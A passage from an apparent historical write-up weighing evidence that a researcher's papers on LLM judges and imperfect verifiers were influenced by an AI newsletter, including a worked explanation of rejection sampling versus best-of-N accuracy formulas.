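The judge paper's acknowledgements list five colleagues and a funder, but not Shah or the newsletter. Its references include none of the three works Dorner is known to have summarized. They do include MMLU, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, also led the work on ImageNet-A that Dorner covered in #64, but MMLU is such a common benchmark that citing it is very weak evidence of a link to the newsletter.

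The judge paper is closer to Dorner's objection in #117 to evaluating an aviation system by its accuracy on single images. It likewise shows that an overall agreement rate reveals too little about which errors a judge makes. The reasoning is similar, but this is weak evidence of influence, since statisticians routinely look beyond overall error rates.

### Imperfect verifiers

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, turned from grading models to improving their answers. A model can produce many answers to a question while a verifier, often another language model, picks one. In rejection sampling, the model keeps trying until an answer scores above a threshold. In best-of-N, it produces N answers and the verifier picks the highest-scoring one. Let π be the share of the model's answers that are correct, T the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and F the share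 of wrong answers that it accepts. For rejection sampling:

accuracy = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

average number of tries = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π))

A stricter threshold lowers both T and F and requires more tries. How much the extra tries help depends on the ROC curve, which relates T to F. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct and two verifiers both start with T = 0.8 and F = 0.2. Each gives 80% accuracy with two tries on average. A stricter threshold then cuts T to 0.4 for both, but cuts F to 0.1 for the first and 0.01 for the second. The first stays at 80% accuracy while using four tries on average, and the second reaches 98% with about five. Results with few tries therefore can't show how well a verifier will do with many. Dorner and colleagues proved this in general and confirmed it in experiments on mathematics questions. They also found that rejection sampling beats best-of-N for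 the same amount of computation, though both approach the same accuracy as computation grows.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends the analysis by considering how well the model's own answers cover the good ones. ICLR accepted *ROC-n-reroll* for its April 2026 conference. The closest link to the newsletter is again #117, which included an argument that an unreliable component can be safe if something detects its failures in time. *ROC-n-reroll* can be used to calculate how much an imperfect detector helps, but the shared subject is only weak evidence that the entry led Dorner to it.
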